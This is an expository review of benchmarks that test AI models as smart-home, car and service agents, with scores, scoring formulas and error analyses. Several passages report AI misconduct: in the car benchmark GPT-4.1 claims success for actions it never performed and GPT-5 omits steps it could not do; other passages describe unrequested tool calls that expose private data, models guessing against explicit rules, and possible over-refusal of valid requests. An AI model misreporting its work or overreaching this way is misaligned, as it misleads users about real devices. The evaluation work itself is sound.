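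Exact match is the percentage of turns in which the model's code matches the reference code character for character. If a model turns off every device on a floor but sends the commands in a different order from the reference, it passes execution match but fails exact match. A no-op also passes execution match, as does a correction that skips the revert but reaches the same final state.

Chen and colleagues also scored two strategies that need no model. Leaving the home as it was when the conversation began scores 35.33% on execution match. Leaving it as it was at the end of the previous turn, which means ignoring the user, scores 71.62%.

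### Scoring the replies

The same Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judges the replies. It reads each reply and the accompanying code, and labels them with one or more of the six dialogue acts. The judge does not see the user's request or the state of the home. It identifies only what the assistant did, and the evaluation program compares its labels with the reference to decide whether the assistant acted correctly. Accuracy is the percentage of turns in which the two sets of labels are identical.

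Accuracy can look respectable even if a model never gets a rare act right. The second score, macro F1, gives each act equal weight. For act $k$, precision $P_k$ is the share of replies labelled $k$ that should have been $k$, and recall $R_k$ is the share of turns calling for $k$ in which the model did it. F1 combines the two, and macro F1 averages the results:

$$F_k = \frac{2 P_k R_k}{P_k + R_k}, \qquad \text{macro F1} = \frac{1}{6} \sum_{k=1}^{6} F_k$$

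A strategy of always choosing the most common act shows the difference. That act is correct in 37.74% of turns, so the strategy's accuracy is 37.74%. For that one act, precision is 0.3774 and recall is 1, which gives

$$F = \frac{2 \times 0.3774 \times 1}{0.3774 + 1} = 0.548$$

The other five acts score zero, so macro F1 is $0.548 / 6 = 0.0913$, or 9.13 on the scale of 0 to 100 used below. An act that is the right choice in only 2% of turns affects macro F1 as much as the most common act.

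### Results

The first five models in the table are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them.

| Model or strategy | Execution match | Exact match | Dialogue-act accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Audio | 57.19 | 1.18 | 18.92 | 9.14 |
| Qwen 2 Audio | 60.94 | 0.45 | 22.35 | 6.21 |
| SALMONN 7B | 48.76 | 1.01 | 21.23 | 6.44 |
| Soundwave | 49.83 | 2.26 | 13.38 | 6.80 |
| Qwen 3 Omni | 59.86 | 47.19 | 28.64 | 14.54 |
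| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 57.30 | 42.50 | 31.55 | 15.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.61 | 63.95 | 63.57 | 42.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.53 | 65.56 | 66.73 | 46.00 |
| Ignoring the user | 71.62 | – | – | – |
| Always the most common act | – | – | 37.74 | 9.13 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on all four measures, but on execution match it beat a baseline that ignores the user by only eight points. Flash-Lite and every open-weight model did worse than that baseline.

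A little arithmetic gives a minimum for how often these models did harm. Let $u$ be a model's success rate on turns where the home should stay as it is, and $c$ its success rate on turns where something should change. Then

$$\text{execution match} = 0.7162\,u + 0.2838\,c$$

Flash-Lite scored 0.5730, so $u$ could be at most 0.80, and only if it failed every turn that called for a change ($c = 0$). This means that in at least a fifth of the turns where the home should have stayed the same, Flash-Lite changed something or wrote code that the evaluation program could not use.

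Under the equation, two very different assistants could both get Pro's score of about 79.5%. One never makes a change when none is needed, but makes only 28% of the required changes correctly. The other makes 78% of the required changes correctly, but fails on a fifth of the turns that needed none.

Chen and colleagues are inconsistent about which turns these scores cover. They write that the code scores apply to turns that require tool calls, but they interpret the 71.62% as the share of turns that require no action on a device. The second account is more plausible, because 159 of the 300 turns checked by human raters needed no code, and status requests need a call that changes nothing. The comparison between the models and the do-nothing strategy holds either way, since both are scored on the same turns.

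All five open-weight models and Flash-Lite were less accurate on dialogue acts than always choosing the most common act would be. Pro's macro F1 was about 21 points below its accuracy, which suggests it did worse on some less common acts.

### Needless calls, wrong devices and wrong values

The weaker open-weight models and the stronger Gemini models made different mistakes in their code. At least 46% of each open-weight model's erroneous calls were needless, meaning the model acted when it should have asked or done nothing. The open-weight models' next most common error was choosing the wrong device, which in a real home could mean unlocking the wrong door or turning on the wrong oven. The Gemini models made fewer of both errors. Their most common error was choosing a wrong value, such as the wrong volume for a speaker.

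Flash-Lite's dialogue acts show the same tendency to act too readily. It missed 93.3% of ambiguous requests, which called for a clarifying question, and 94.0% of redundant ones. Pro missed only 10.6% of the ambiguous requests.

The system prompt, a fixed set of instructions at the start of the input, told every model never to guess and not to perform redundant actions. Flash-Lite's failures are more striking because it guessed despite the explicit rule. Pro's success is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the larger models may be better at recognising ambiguity or simply better at obeying the instruction. They did not test the models without the rules, so the results do not show how often Pro would ask without them.

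### Three examples help only a little

To test whether the open-weight models failed because the task was unfamiliar, Chen and colleagues added three randomly chosen examples to the prompt (few-shot prompting). Qwen 3 Omni's exact match rose from 47.19% to 52.36%, but its execution match rose by only one point, to 60.87%. Its dialogue-act accuracy rose from 28.64% to 30.43%. The examples seem to have helped it more with how to write the code than with when to act.

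The other models gave mixed results. SALMONN's execution match rose from 48.76% to 58.13%, while Soundwave's fell from 49.83% to 41.60%. SALMONN's dialogue-act accuracy also rose, from 21.23% to 25.58%, but its macro F1 fell from 6.44 to 4.48. No open-weight model reached the score a system would get by ignoring the user. Three random examples can illustrate all six dialogue acts only if some contain more than one, so examples chosen to cover ambiguity, redundancy and corrections might have helped more.

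### Confirmations or missing items

Chen and colleagues give two accounts of where the Gemini models failed most. In the main text, they write that Pro failed on 73.0% of the turns where it should have confirmed a valid request. In an appendix discussing the same chart, they write that all the Gemini models had error rates above 70% on turns where the models should have reported that something did not exist.

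Both statements could be true, but they describe opposite faults. The first is reluctance to carry out valid requests, which a developer would want to correct by making the assistant less cautious. The second is trying to act on things that aren't there, which calls for more caution. Pro's execution match of 79.53% is compatible with either fault, because Pro could have reached that score while making only 28% of the required changes. But its most common coding error was writing calls with wrong values, whereas an assistant that refused most valid requests would mainly leave calls out. This makes the appendix's account somewhat more likely.

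The judge's instructions may have added to the errors on missing items. They define the missing-item act only as failing to find a routine to delete or update, while the definition given to the tested models also covers devices. If the judge applied its definition literally, it would have given a different label to a correct reply such as "there is no lamp in the garage".

### How reliable are the labels?

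To check the reference answers, Chen and colleagues recruited 14 raters with graduate training in computer science and had three of them examine each of the 300 sampled turns. A majority judged the dialogue act correct in 92.33% of turns, and the code correct in 92.91% of the 141 turns that needed code. An assistant that followed the rules perfectly would therefore lose about eight points of accuracy to wrong labels. Pro was about 33 points short of a perfect score, so label errors explain only part of the gap.

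The raters judged the answers against the same rules that the models received. Their agreement shows that the labels follow those rules, including the rule about refusing redundant requests, but it doesn't show whether users would want such requests refused.

The raters checked the reference answers but not the labels the judge gave the models' replies. Flash-Lite, which did very badly as an assistant, rewrote the users' requests and judged every reply. It may still be an adequate judge, because recognising a clarifying question is much easier than knowing when to ask one. But a turn counts as correct only if the judge's labels exactly match the reference labels. If the judge labels a reply as both a confirmation and a status report, and the reference has only the confirmation, the whole turn counts as wrong.

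### Mishearing and misjudging

The models received every request as synthetic speech, so some of the errors may come from mishearing. A model that confuses "fifteen" with "fifty" will set the wrong volume even if it makes no other mistake. Chen and colleagues did not run the same requests as text, which would have separated mishearing from bad decisions.

Other studies suggest that the distinction matters most for weaker models. In *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?*, Xin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 model configurations on videos of people making spoken requests. Adding the request as text improved 27 of them. Of the models they examined closely, the weakest gained most and the strongest changed little. Some of the open-weight models' failures on MIST may therefore be failures to understand the audio.

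Synthetic speech probably also makes the test easier than use in a real home. MIST has three accents and uniform random noise, but no background television or second person talking. *BFCL Audio*, a set of about 6,200 spoken tool-calling tasks, adds realistic noise, accents and stumbles to the speech. Noise made every system noticeably worse, and even the best system's score dropped by about 10%.

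### Newer models

The Gemini 2.5 models date from 2025, and Google has since replaced them several times. In September 2026, Google limited access to developers already using them (Google, 2026). According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Google's announcements, requests for 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December, and requests for 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Anyone who repeats the MIST test through the Gemini API under the old names will be testing different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the test's judge, remains available, so researchers can still use it to score newer models.

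Two later studies compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with its successors on related tasks, though neither uses MIST. *OmniSmartHome* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) gave models spoken requests together with a view of the room and its sounds. When the speech named the device, Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved the user's goal in 80.5% of episodes and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 81.0%, close to people's 82.1%. Across all requests, including those that relied on pointing or on a device's sound, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 63.1% of episodes and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 73.4%.

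We can learn little from those figures about how models handle redundant requests or when they ask clarifying questions. Jung and colleagues set up each synthetic home so that the user's goal was not yet met, so no request was redundant. When the wording was ambiguous, the model was supposed to infer the device from the scene rather than ask.

The videos used by Xin and colleagues include requests with an unclear goal, where the assistant should ask. They involve no device control. A reply earns half credit for responding to the right request in the right way and full credit if its content is also correct. On this scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 53.0, and Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026, scored 61.0, the highest of any model tested. On requests that the speaker revised partway through, 2.5 Pro scored 55.5, Argon scored 64.0, and Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest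 score, 70.1.

Reasoning also helped on unclear requests. The version of Qwen3-Omni that reasons before answering scored 42.1, compared with 26.2 for the version that answers directly. MIST requires models to write the command before the reply, so a model that does not reason first must choose an action before it has written anything about whether the request was clear.

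## Simulated homes, cars and services that carry out the agent's actions

MIST resets the home to the correct state after every turn, so an assistant's mistakes don't affect the state of the home in later turns. Other tests use a simulator that carries out each command, keeps the result and reports back. The assistant can read the error from an invalid command and try again, but if it switches off the wrong light, its next step starts with that light off.

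ToolSandbox, which Lu and colleagues first released in 2024, was an early test of this kind. Kirmayr, Stappen and André (2026), in *CAR-bench*, trace tests like this back to τ-bench, which combined a simulated user, working tools and written rules. ToolSandbox added tools that work only if another tool has set something correctly, as in the example of the message and the cellular service. A test that compares the model's call with a reference call can't include this problem, because its calls never fail. Later simulators include such dependencies across whole homes and cars.

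### From a command to a score

HomeEnv, the simulator behind *SMH-Bench*, stores each device as a set of attributes and a set of services. An attribute has a current value and a permitted range, and a service is a short piece of code that changes attributes. For example, `set_brightness` accepts a whole number from 1 to 100 and sets the light's brightness to that number. HomeEnv checks each call and runs the code if the call is valid. It always returns an observation, which contains either the requested data or a report of whether the command worked.

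Each test task is a tuple

$$\tau = (H_0, u, C, M, g)$$

where $H_0$ is the home at the start, $u$ the user's request, $C$ the conversation so far, $M$ what the system remembers about the user, and $g$ the goal. The goal can be a set of device values, a correct answer, a clarifying question or a routine. If the request calls for device control, the agent's calls $a_1, \dots, a_n$ take the home from $H_0$ to $H_n$. The agent passes if $H_n$ satisfies $g$ and

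$$X_n(d) = X_0(d) \quad \text{for every device } d \text{ outside the request}$$

This is a final-state check. In the interactive setting, the program compares snapshots of the home from before and after the run and ignores what the agent says it did. Answers and clarifying questions have no final state to compare, so GPT-5 judges them. Its judgments matched those of human reviewers in 98% of 200 sampled cases.

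One task asks the agent to turn on the kitchen-area lights that are off and set them to 70%. An agent that has to look up the devices first lists the lights in the room and finds four. It reads the status and services of each and learns that one is part of a combined fan and light, so its command has to be `light.turn_on` rather than `turn_on`. It then sends eight commands, two per light, making 13 calls in total. An agent that has a summary of the home writes the same eight commands in a single message and gets no second try if one is wrong.

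### When querying the home helps

The two settings of *SMH-Bench* differ in exactly this way, and they changed the results of 13 models in opposite directions on two kinds of task:

| Task and model | Summary in the prompt | Agent queries the home |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.3% | 91.3% |
| Ambiguous requests, GPT-5.4 | 78.0% | 84.7% |
| Routines, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.7% | 68.7% |
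| Routines, GPT-5.4 | 65.3% | 49.3% |

Twelve of the 13 models did better on ambiguous requests when they could query the home. Queries let a model check the home before deciding whether to act or ask a question, while with the summary it has to decide at once. Among the errors the researchers classified for Claude with the summary, 46 were actions where it should have asked, and 14 were questions where it should have acted.

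Claude also gained more in the largest home, where its score rose from 50.0% to 93.3%, than in small homes, where it rose from 76.0% to 93.3%. A long summary seems to have made it harder for Claude to detect unclear requests. The output format may also account for some of the gain. The summary setting requires a strictly structured message, while the interactive setting ends with an ordinary sentence. Another 58 of Claude's errors in the summary setting were failed requests or messages that the program couldn't parse.

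For routines, the interactive setting adds a step that the model can leave out: calling the tool that creates the routine. GPT-5.4 often finished without specifying a trigger, an error it made 44 times with queries and 26 times with the summary. It also specified the wrong trigger more often with queries, 18 times compared with 4. *SMH-Bench* attributes the drop to errors that build up over several steps. GPT-5.4 lost 17 points even in small homes, which average about six devices, so the difficulty of searching a large home can't be the main reason.

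Querying does not have to make routines worse. Seven models lost ground, five gained, and Claude stayed the same.

Reasoning mattered more when the model worked from a summary than when it used queries. Switching off DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning lowered its score by 18.3 points with the summary and 7.3 points with queries. Similarly, in the file-lock experiments, a small model given an accurate state table still needed to reason about what the table allowed.

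### Mistakes in building routines

Routines were among the hardest tasks for nearly every model. The best score on them in either setting was 70.7%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro with the summary. The same model scored 95.3% on commands to a single device.

A routine has more parts to get right. One user asks for the vacuum to start and a bedroom fan to go to high every day at 2 p.m. if the kitchen is still above 35 degrees. The agent has to write the time in a seven-field code, write the temperature condition as a formula that refers to a specific sensor, and attach both actions. The checker compares the trigger times with those of a reference routine, tests whether the condition holds in the same device states as the reference's, then runs the actions and compares the resulting state of the home. If the user names two separate times, the agent has to create two routines.

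In one recorded failure, a user wanted the stair and corridor lights to come on at half brightness whenever a sensor detected someone. The agent understood the request and looked up the sensors several times. It then stopped to ask about sensors that were only partly available, and never created the routine.

Agents can make similar mistakes with ordinary commands. Another agent, asked to start a water heater, found the right device and read that the command needed a mode, a water quantity and a temperature. It sent only the mode, so HomeEnv rejected the call and the heater stayed off.

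### Larger homes

*SMH-Bench* has three sizes of home. The small ones average 5.5 devices and the medium ones 35, and the large one has 135 devices in 31 rooms. Success fell with size for all of these models in the interactive setting:

| Model | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2% | 81.2% | 78.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0% | 81.2% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.1% | 76.1% | 70.9% |
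| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.6% | 68.8% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 65.8% | 48.8% | 44.5% |

The averages don't show how much the loss varies by type of request. Gemini's success on single-device commands barely changed between the small homes and the large one, from 96.0% to 93.3%. On requests that involve several devices, it fell from 95.2% to 74.0%, and DeepSeek's fell from 80.8% to 14.0%. A typical request is to turn on the fans and air conditioners in every room with humidity above 60%, except the hallway. The agent has to check every room, so a larger home gives it more chances to miss one. Gemini did better in the large home than in the small ones on requests that relied on a user's remembered preferences.

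Limits on the number of calls may explain part of the drop. One agent had ten calls to prepare a reception room for guests. It used six of them to inspect lights one by one, and ran out after adjusting one light but not the air conditioning or music. The kitchen-light run described above took 13 calls and would have failed under the same limit. DeepSeek had 75 errors of this type in the interactive setting.

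All 220 large-home tasks also take place in the same home, so any oddity in its layout affects the whole large-home column. The small and medium tasks use many different homes.

### Effects that take time

In HomeEnv, a command takes effect immediately and completely, whereas effects in SimuHome, the simulator of Seo and colleagues, build up gradually. SimuHome advances in ticks of $\Delta t = 0.1$ seconds. At each tick it adds up the effects of all running devices on a quantity $x$, such as the temperature, and then pulls the result slightly back towards the room's natural level $b$:

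$$\tilde{x}_{n+1} = x_n + \sum_i \Delta x_{i,n}, \qquad x_{n+1} = \tilde{x}_{n+1} + \alpha\,\Delta t\,(b - \tilde{x}_{n+1})$$

Once every device is off, the gap between $x$ and $b$ is multiplied by $1 - \alpha\,\Delta t$ each tick, so it halves in about $\ln 2 / \alpha$ seconds. With the simulator's default values of $\alpha$, halving takes 58 minutes for temperature, 69 seconds for humidity and 7 seconds for dust in the air. An agent that reads the thermometer just after switching on the air conditioner will see almost no change, and has to know that this doesn't mean the command failed.

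Delays also complicate scoring. When a request called for more or less light, GPT-4.1 tended to fade the lamp over two or three seconds. The test read the brightness while the lamp was still fading and recorded a failure. When Seo and colleagues waited three seconds before checking, GPT-4.1's success on requests with an implied goal rose from 44% to 62%.

The benchmark has 600 episodes, 50 for each of 12 categories. Half are impossible to carry out as stated, and the agent has to explain why. Seo and colleagues tested 18 agents, and the table gives percentage results for three of them as "possible / impossible".

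| Request | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about the state | 98 / 82 | 96 / 78 | 100 / 94 |
| Implied wish ("It feels too sticky") | 44 / 44 | 60 / 56 | 80 / 50 |
| Explicit command | 84 / 88 | 76 / 72 | 86 / 92 |
| Act at a set time | 50 / 12 | 44 / 94 | 60 / 100 |
| Act when a device finishes | 46 / 34 | 60 / 76 | 72 / 92 |
| Coordinate several running devices | 34 / 32 | 46 / 50 | 56 / 44 |

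Scheduling was the hardest kind of request overall. In the impossible version of the fourth row, a user might say that it is 6 p.m. and ask for the kitchen light to turn on in five minutes, at 6:05, when it is not 6 p.m. GPT-4.1 usually accepted the stated time. Across the three kinds of scheduling, it failed on 111 impossible requests, and in 95 of them it did not detect the contradiction. GPT-5.1, which reasons before acting, detected every wrong clock time, but it averaged 121 seconds on possible requests for a set time, compared with 27 for GPT-4.1.

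When GPT-4.1 failed on an implied request that the home could not fulfill, it had usually identified the obstacle but responded badly. For example, when asked to warm the kitchen, which had no heat pump, it turned on the heat pump in the living room.

### Scheduling gives no error message

Seo and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to what the tools return. An invalid command returns an error immediately, and in more than 40% of the successful episodes with explicit commands, the model recovered from an invalid call. The scheduling tool only confirms that it has stored the plan, and the agent receives no error if a command in the plan later fails.

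Two experiments tested this explanation on the 85 feasible scheduling requests that GPT-4.1 had failed. In one, the simulator prompted the model every five minutes to review its plan, and prompted it again to check the home after the plan had run. GPT-4.1 then completed 7 of the 85 requests. In the other, a simulated user told the model that the device was not in the expected state, and the model completed 52.

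GPT-4.1 could therefore repair most of its faulty plans when told that they had failed, but it rarely detected the failures by checking. Seo and colleagues treat the second result as an upper limit, because the notice came from a system that already had access to the intended outcome. In an ordinary home, only the user knows this, and the user discovers the failure when the light doesn't come on. The researchers suggest that an agent could run its plan in a fast simulation of the home before storing it.

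### Requests for things the home doesn't have

*HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) focuses on invalid requests, such as an instruction to an air purifier in a room that has none. Its dataset has more than 170,000 instructions for 100 virtual homes, each with at least 47 devices. The prompt lists every device, its state and its commands. The model has to write a command for each valid part of a request and the word `error_input` for each invalid part.

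GPT-4o recognised 79.07% of invalid requests that concerned a single device. It succeeded on none of the requests that named several devices and were invalid in every part. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised its success rate on these requests to 61.86%.

A score of zero suggests that GPT-4o tried to operate devices that didn't exist, but the other measure in the study makes a milder explanation more likely. These requests had 2.30 parts on average. Suppose a model wrote `error_input` once for the whole request instead of once per part. Its precision would be 1 and its recall $1/2.30$, which gives

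$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times (1/2.30)}{1 + 1/2.30} = 0.61$$

and it would fail every request. GPT-4o's F1 without examples was 0.55. It may well have seen that the requests were invalid and reported this in the wrong format, which is easy to correct with examples.

Requests that mixed valid and invalid parts remained difficult even with examples. GPT-4o got 23.35% of them completely right, and o3-mini, the best model in the study, got 38.49%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their errors will probably stay relevant longer than their scores. GPT-4o wrongly refused to set a bedroom light to 50% because the light was off. When asked to lower a volume of 28 by 3, it set the volume to 20 instead of 25. The prompt included the correct state both times. About 43% of GPT-4o's errors involved overlooking or misreading something in the prompt, such as a current value or the absence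 of a device.

### A car assistant, tested three times

Kirmayr and colleagues, two of whom work at BMW, built a simulated car with 58 tools for windows, climate, lights, navigation, charging and messages. A language model plays the driver, and the assistant has to follow 19 rules. It may open the sunroof only if the sunshade is open or opening, for instance, and has to check the weather first. The car has 100 ordinary tasks and two special kinds:

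- **Missing capability (90 tasks).** The researchers remove a tool, one of its arguments or part of its output, and the assistant has to admit that it can't do what the driver wants.
- **Ambiguity (50 tasks).** The assistant has to resolve an unclear request from the car's state or the driver's stored preferences if it can, and ask only if several options remain. "Close the window fully" needs no question if only one window is open.

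Besides checking the final state, the scoring compares the car's state after each of the assistant's turns with the states that a correct sequence of actions could produce. An assistant that opens the wrong window and closes it in a later turn still fails, because a window that moves unexpectedly can distract the driver.

Each task runs several times, since a driver needs an assistant that works every time. Let $r_t^{(j)}$ be 1 if the assistant solves task $t$ on run $j$, and 0 otherwise. For $T$ tasks and $k$ runs of each, the consistency measure is

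$$\text{Pass\textasciicircum}k = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_t^{(j)} = k\right]$$

which is the share of tasks solved on every run. Pass@$k$ is the share solved at least once. An assistant that solves a task on one run out of three gets credit for it under Pass@3 but not under Pass^3. The table gives Pass^3 in percent.

| Model | Ordinary | Missing capability | Ambiguity |
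|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 48 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 66 | 60 | 36 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61 | 57 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53 | 34 | 28 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57 | 31 | 22 |

GPT-5 solved 68% of ambiguous tasks at least once in three runs and 36% in all three, a measure called Pass^3. It therefore never solved 32% and solved another 32% only sometimes. If every task had been equally hard, its average success rate of 46% would have given a Pass^3 of only $0.46^3$, or about 10%. The actual figure was higher because GPT-5 solved some tasks reliably and consistently failed others. A single run per task would not have identified the tasks it solved only sometimes.

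About 90% of GPT-5's failures on ambiguous tasks happened because it acted on a best guess, or asked the driver, before looking up the information available from the car. On ordinary tasks, it sometimes checked the weather before opening the sunroof and sometimes didn't, although the same rule applied each time.

The models also handled missing capabilities differently. In about 40% of its failures, GPT-4.1 reported success for an action that it hadn't carried out or that didn't exist. GPT-5 was more likely to omit that it had been unable to do something, typically a secondary step such as the weather check, and did so in about 70% of its failures. A driver would find this omission much harder to detect than a sunroof that stays shut.

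*TRACE* (2026), a later paper that describes a way to make agents more consistent, uses the same simulated car test and measures success over one, two and three runs.

### When the world changes during the task

In most of these simulators, little happens that the agent didn't set in motion. Hui, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STT-Arena*, added events that interrupt the agent's plan. Each event has a condition $c$, which depends on the state $s$ and on the time and place $x$, and an effect $e$. Whenever the condition holds, the simulator changes the state by itself:

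$$\text{if } c(s, x) = 1, \quad s \leftarrow e(s)$$

The 227 tasks cover services such as travel booking and delivery rather than homes. Before accepting a task, the researchers had one agent write a plan that ignored the event and another agent follow that plan, to confirm that the event made it fail. Some tasks become impossible after the event, and the agent has to say so.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded on 35.39% of tasks, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2 at 32.16% and GPT-5.4-mini at 12.92%. Even with eight attempts per task and credit for any success, the best model stayed below 50%. When Hui and colleagues removed the events from the tasks, all four models they compared did better, and their ranking changed. A high score in a static environment therefore doesn't guarantee a high score in a changing one. The tasks were designed to make the first plan fail, so these percentages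 don't indicate how often an assistant would fail in ordinary use.

Hui and colleagues found that agents often kept acting on an outdated state. In one run, an event blocked the route an agent had planned. The agent kept sending the same routing command with nearly the same arguments and never checked what had changed. It could see the errors but evidently treated them as temporary faults.

Changes that cause no error are harder to notice. Hui and colleagues illustrate this with a user who wants the cheapest flight. The agent looks up the fares and chooses one, and then the prices change. If it books its original choice, the booking may well succeed even though that flight is no longer the cheapest. To avoid this, the agent has to check the fares again just before it pays.

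Agents that did adapt often stopped too soon. In another recorded run, the agent moved resources to cover a shortage and saw that the transfer had worked. The resources were not enough, but the agent finished without checking.

### What the simulators leave out

A query to a simulated home always returns the true state, because the simulator's record is the state. In a real house, the record can be wrong because someone has propped open a window that has no sensor, or because a bulb has burnt out while the system still lists it as on. SimuHome doesn't model windows that let in heat or a circuit breaker that trips under load, though Seo and colleagues describe how to add both. Of these tests, STT-Arena has the events closest to unreported changes, but the agent can still find the true state with a query.

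Simulated commands also don't get lost in transit. HomeEnv either applies a call or rejects it, and returns the result to the agent. Li and colleagues consider it an advantage that virtual devices have no mechanical delay, because this makes testing faster. SimuHome copies the commands of Matter, an industry standard for smart-home devices, but not the network layer beneath them. An agent in these homes is therefore unlikely to encounter a case where the device receives a command but the confirmation is lost. The tests also omit safeguards that real products have. Kirmayr and colleagues rely on the assistant to follow the safety rules, and note that a production car would normally have separate software to check critical actions.

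Simulated users may be the largest simplification. Language models wrote or drafted the requests in all three home benchmarks. The simulated driver is told not to object if the assistant does something wrong that the driver never asked for, whereas a real driver whose window suddenly opened would object at once. The simulated driver also communicates by text, and no passenger ever joins the conversation to ask for a different temperature.

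The simulated driver also makes mistakes. Kirmayr and colleagues read through GPT-5's failures over five runs of every task and found 12 driver errors in 500 ordinary conversations and 7 in 250 conversations with ambiguous requests. Because the consistency measure requires success on every run, these errors made GPT-5 fail 6 of the 100 ordinary tasks and 4 of the 50 ambiguous ones.

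## Measurements of unnecessary actions

Most of the simulated homes and cars score the state that an assistant's actions produce. An assistant therefore loses nothing by reading the same sensor five times, or by switching on a light that is already on. Other studies do count such calls, but the word "redundant" covers three different things in them:

| Kind | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No-op | Sending "turn on" to a light that is on | A short delay, and often a false "I've turned it on" |
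| Repeated reading | Reading the thermostat twice when nothing could have changed in between | Time and computing |
| Unrequested extra | Fetching the door lock's history, or closing the blinds, when the user asked only for the temperature | Exposed private data, or a change the user has to notice and undo |

A repeated reading also slows later steps. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) points out that each result stays in the prompt, so the model processes it again at every later step.

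### Sending a command more than once

How much damage a repeated command does depends on whether it is idempotent. Suppose the assistant sends each of these commands once, twice or three times:

| Times sent | "Set to 40", light at 70 | "Raise by 10", light at 40 | "Toggle", light off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 50 | on |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | off |
| 3 | 40 | 70 | on |

Each extra "raise by 10" makes the light brighter until it reaches its maximum, and a second toggle undoes the change the user asked for.

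An assistant that knows the light is at 40 can send "set to 50" instead of "raise by 10", so that repeating the command doesn't brighten the light again. But if the reading is out of date because someone has since raised the light to 70, "set to 50" dims it. Even "set to 40" is safe to repeat only while nobody else adjusts the light, because a late second copy would overwrite a change made by hand.

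### Calls beyond what the user asked for

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OVERACT*, measured unrequested extras. Their test has 240 tasks in eight areas, including smart homes, banking and healthcare, and each area has six tools. Annotators identified the smallest set of tools that would satisfy the literal request. The main measure compares the tools that the model called with that set:

$$\text{scope inflation ratio} = \frac{|A_{\text{actual}}|}{|A_{\text{minimal}}|}$$

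A request to check a bank balance needs one tool. A model that also fetches the transaction history and card details scores 3.

All seven models tested had an average ratio above 1, from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. This amounts to about 0.7 extra calls per request. A model that calls one wrong tool instead of the right one also scores 1, so a low ratio doesn't always mean good tool choice. DeepSeek-v3 had the lowest ratio but also called the smallest share of the tools it needed, so it seems to have made fewer calls overall rather than chosen tools better.

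Each task came in a precise, a moderately specific and a vague wording, all with the same minimal set. The ratio was close to 1 for precise requests and about 2.7 for vague ones. But someone who asks vaguely may want more than the literal minimum, so Zhang and colleagues had people judge 340 of the excess calls:

| Judgment | Precise requests (30 calls) | Moderately specific (105 calls) | Vague (205 calls) | All (340 calls) |
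|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not want the call | 93.3% | 79.0% | 63.9% | 71.2% |
| Had no preference | 6.7% | 13.3% | 20.5% | 17.0% |
| Wanted the call | 0.0% | 7.6% | 15.6% | 11.8% |

The overall figure of 71.2% mostly reflects vague requests, which account for 60% of the calls judged. The sample may also be unusual, because its 100 episodes averaged 3.4 excess calls each, nearly five times the average in the main experiment.

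The ratio counts distinct tools, so five calls to the same tool count once, and a no-op counts as necessary if it uses a required tool. OverAct therefore measures neither repeated readings nor no-ops. Most of the excess was data fetching, and half of it was information closely related to the request. The results provide little evidence of how often an assistant closes blinds that nobody mentioned.

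Zhang and colleagues interpret the pattern as a matter of costs. Let $c^-$ be the cost of leaving out a needed call and $c^+$ the cost of making a needless one. Calling a tool is worthwhile when the probability that the request needs it exceeds

$$\tau = \frac{c^+}{c^- + c^+}$$

If an omission is nine times as bad as a needless call, the threshold is 0.1, so it makes sense to call a tool with an 11% chance of being needed. When a request is vague, many tools have at least that chance. The researchers offer this as a way to organise the results and do not claim that models carry out such a calculation. This framing fits their finding that changing the randomness of the models' output made no clear difference.

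### Repeated readings

In *MEMTRACK*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) asked agents questions about simulated software companies whose records were spread across chat messages, work tickets and code. A language model judged a call redundant if an earlier call had already covered it, as when an agent lists every ticket and then fetches one of them. By this measure, 20.6% of GPT-5's calls and 23.7% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's were redundant. The share rose slightly for both models when they were given tools for storing and searching memories. In one run, a GPT-5 agent listed the unread messages on its 11th call and again on its 23rd.

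Repeating a reading might be correct in a house, because a temperature reading from twelve calls ago may be out of date. The flight-booking agent described earlier also needed to check the fares again before paying. A repeated reading is unnecessary only if the value could not have changed, and counting identical calls does not establish that.

Ye and colleagues used a broader definition. They examined 221 runs of two Qwen3.5 models on GAIA, a set of questions that often require long web searches. A judge model labelled a call removable if the agent could have skipped it or merged it with a neighbouring call. At least one removable call appeared in 82.8% of runs, and 68.0% of all calls were removable. The researchers sorted the waste in those runs into three forms:

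| Form of waste | Share of runs with waste | Wrong answers in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that returned nothing new and useful | 90.7% | 42.2% |
| Near-copies of an earlier call | 63.4% | 68.1% |
| Side searches while a useful clue went unused | 41.5% | 73.7% |

Runs with repeated calls ended in wrong answers more often than runs with calls that were unhelpful but not repeated, though difficult questions could cause both the repetition and the errors. In the worst cases, the agent repeated nearly the same call until it reached the limit of 20 and never answered.

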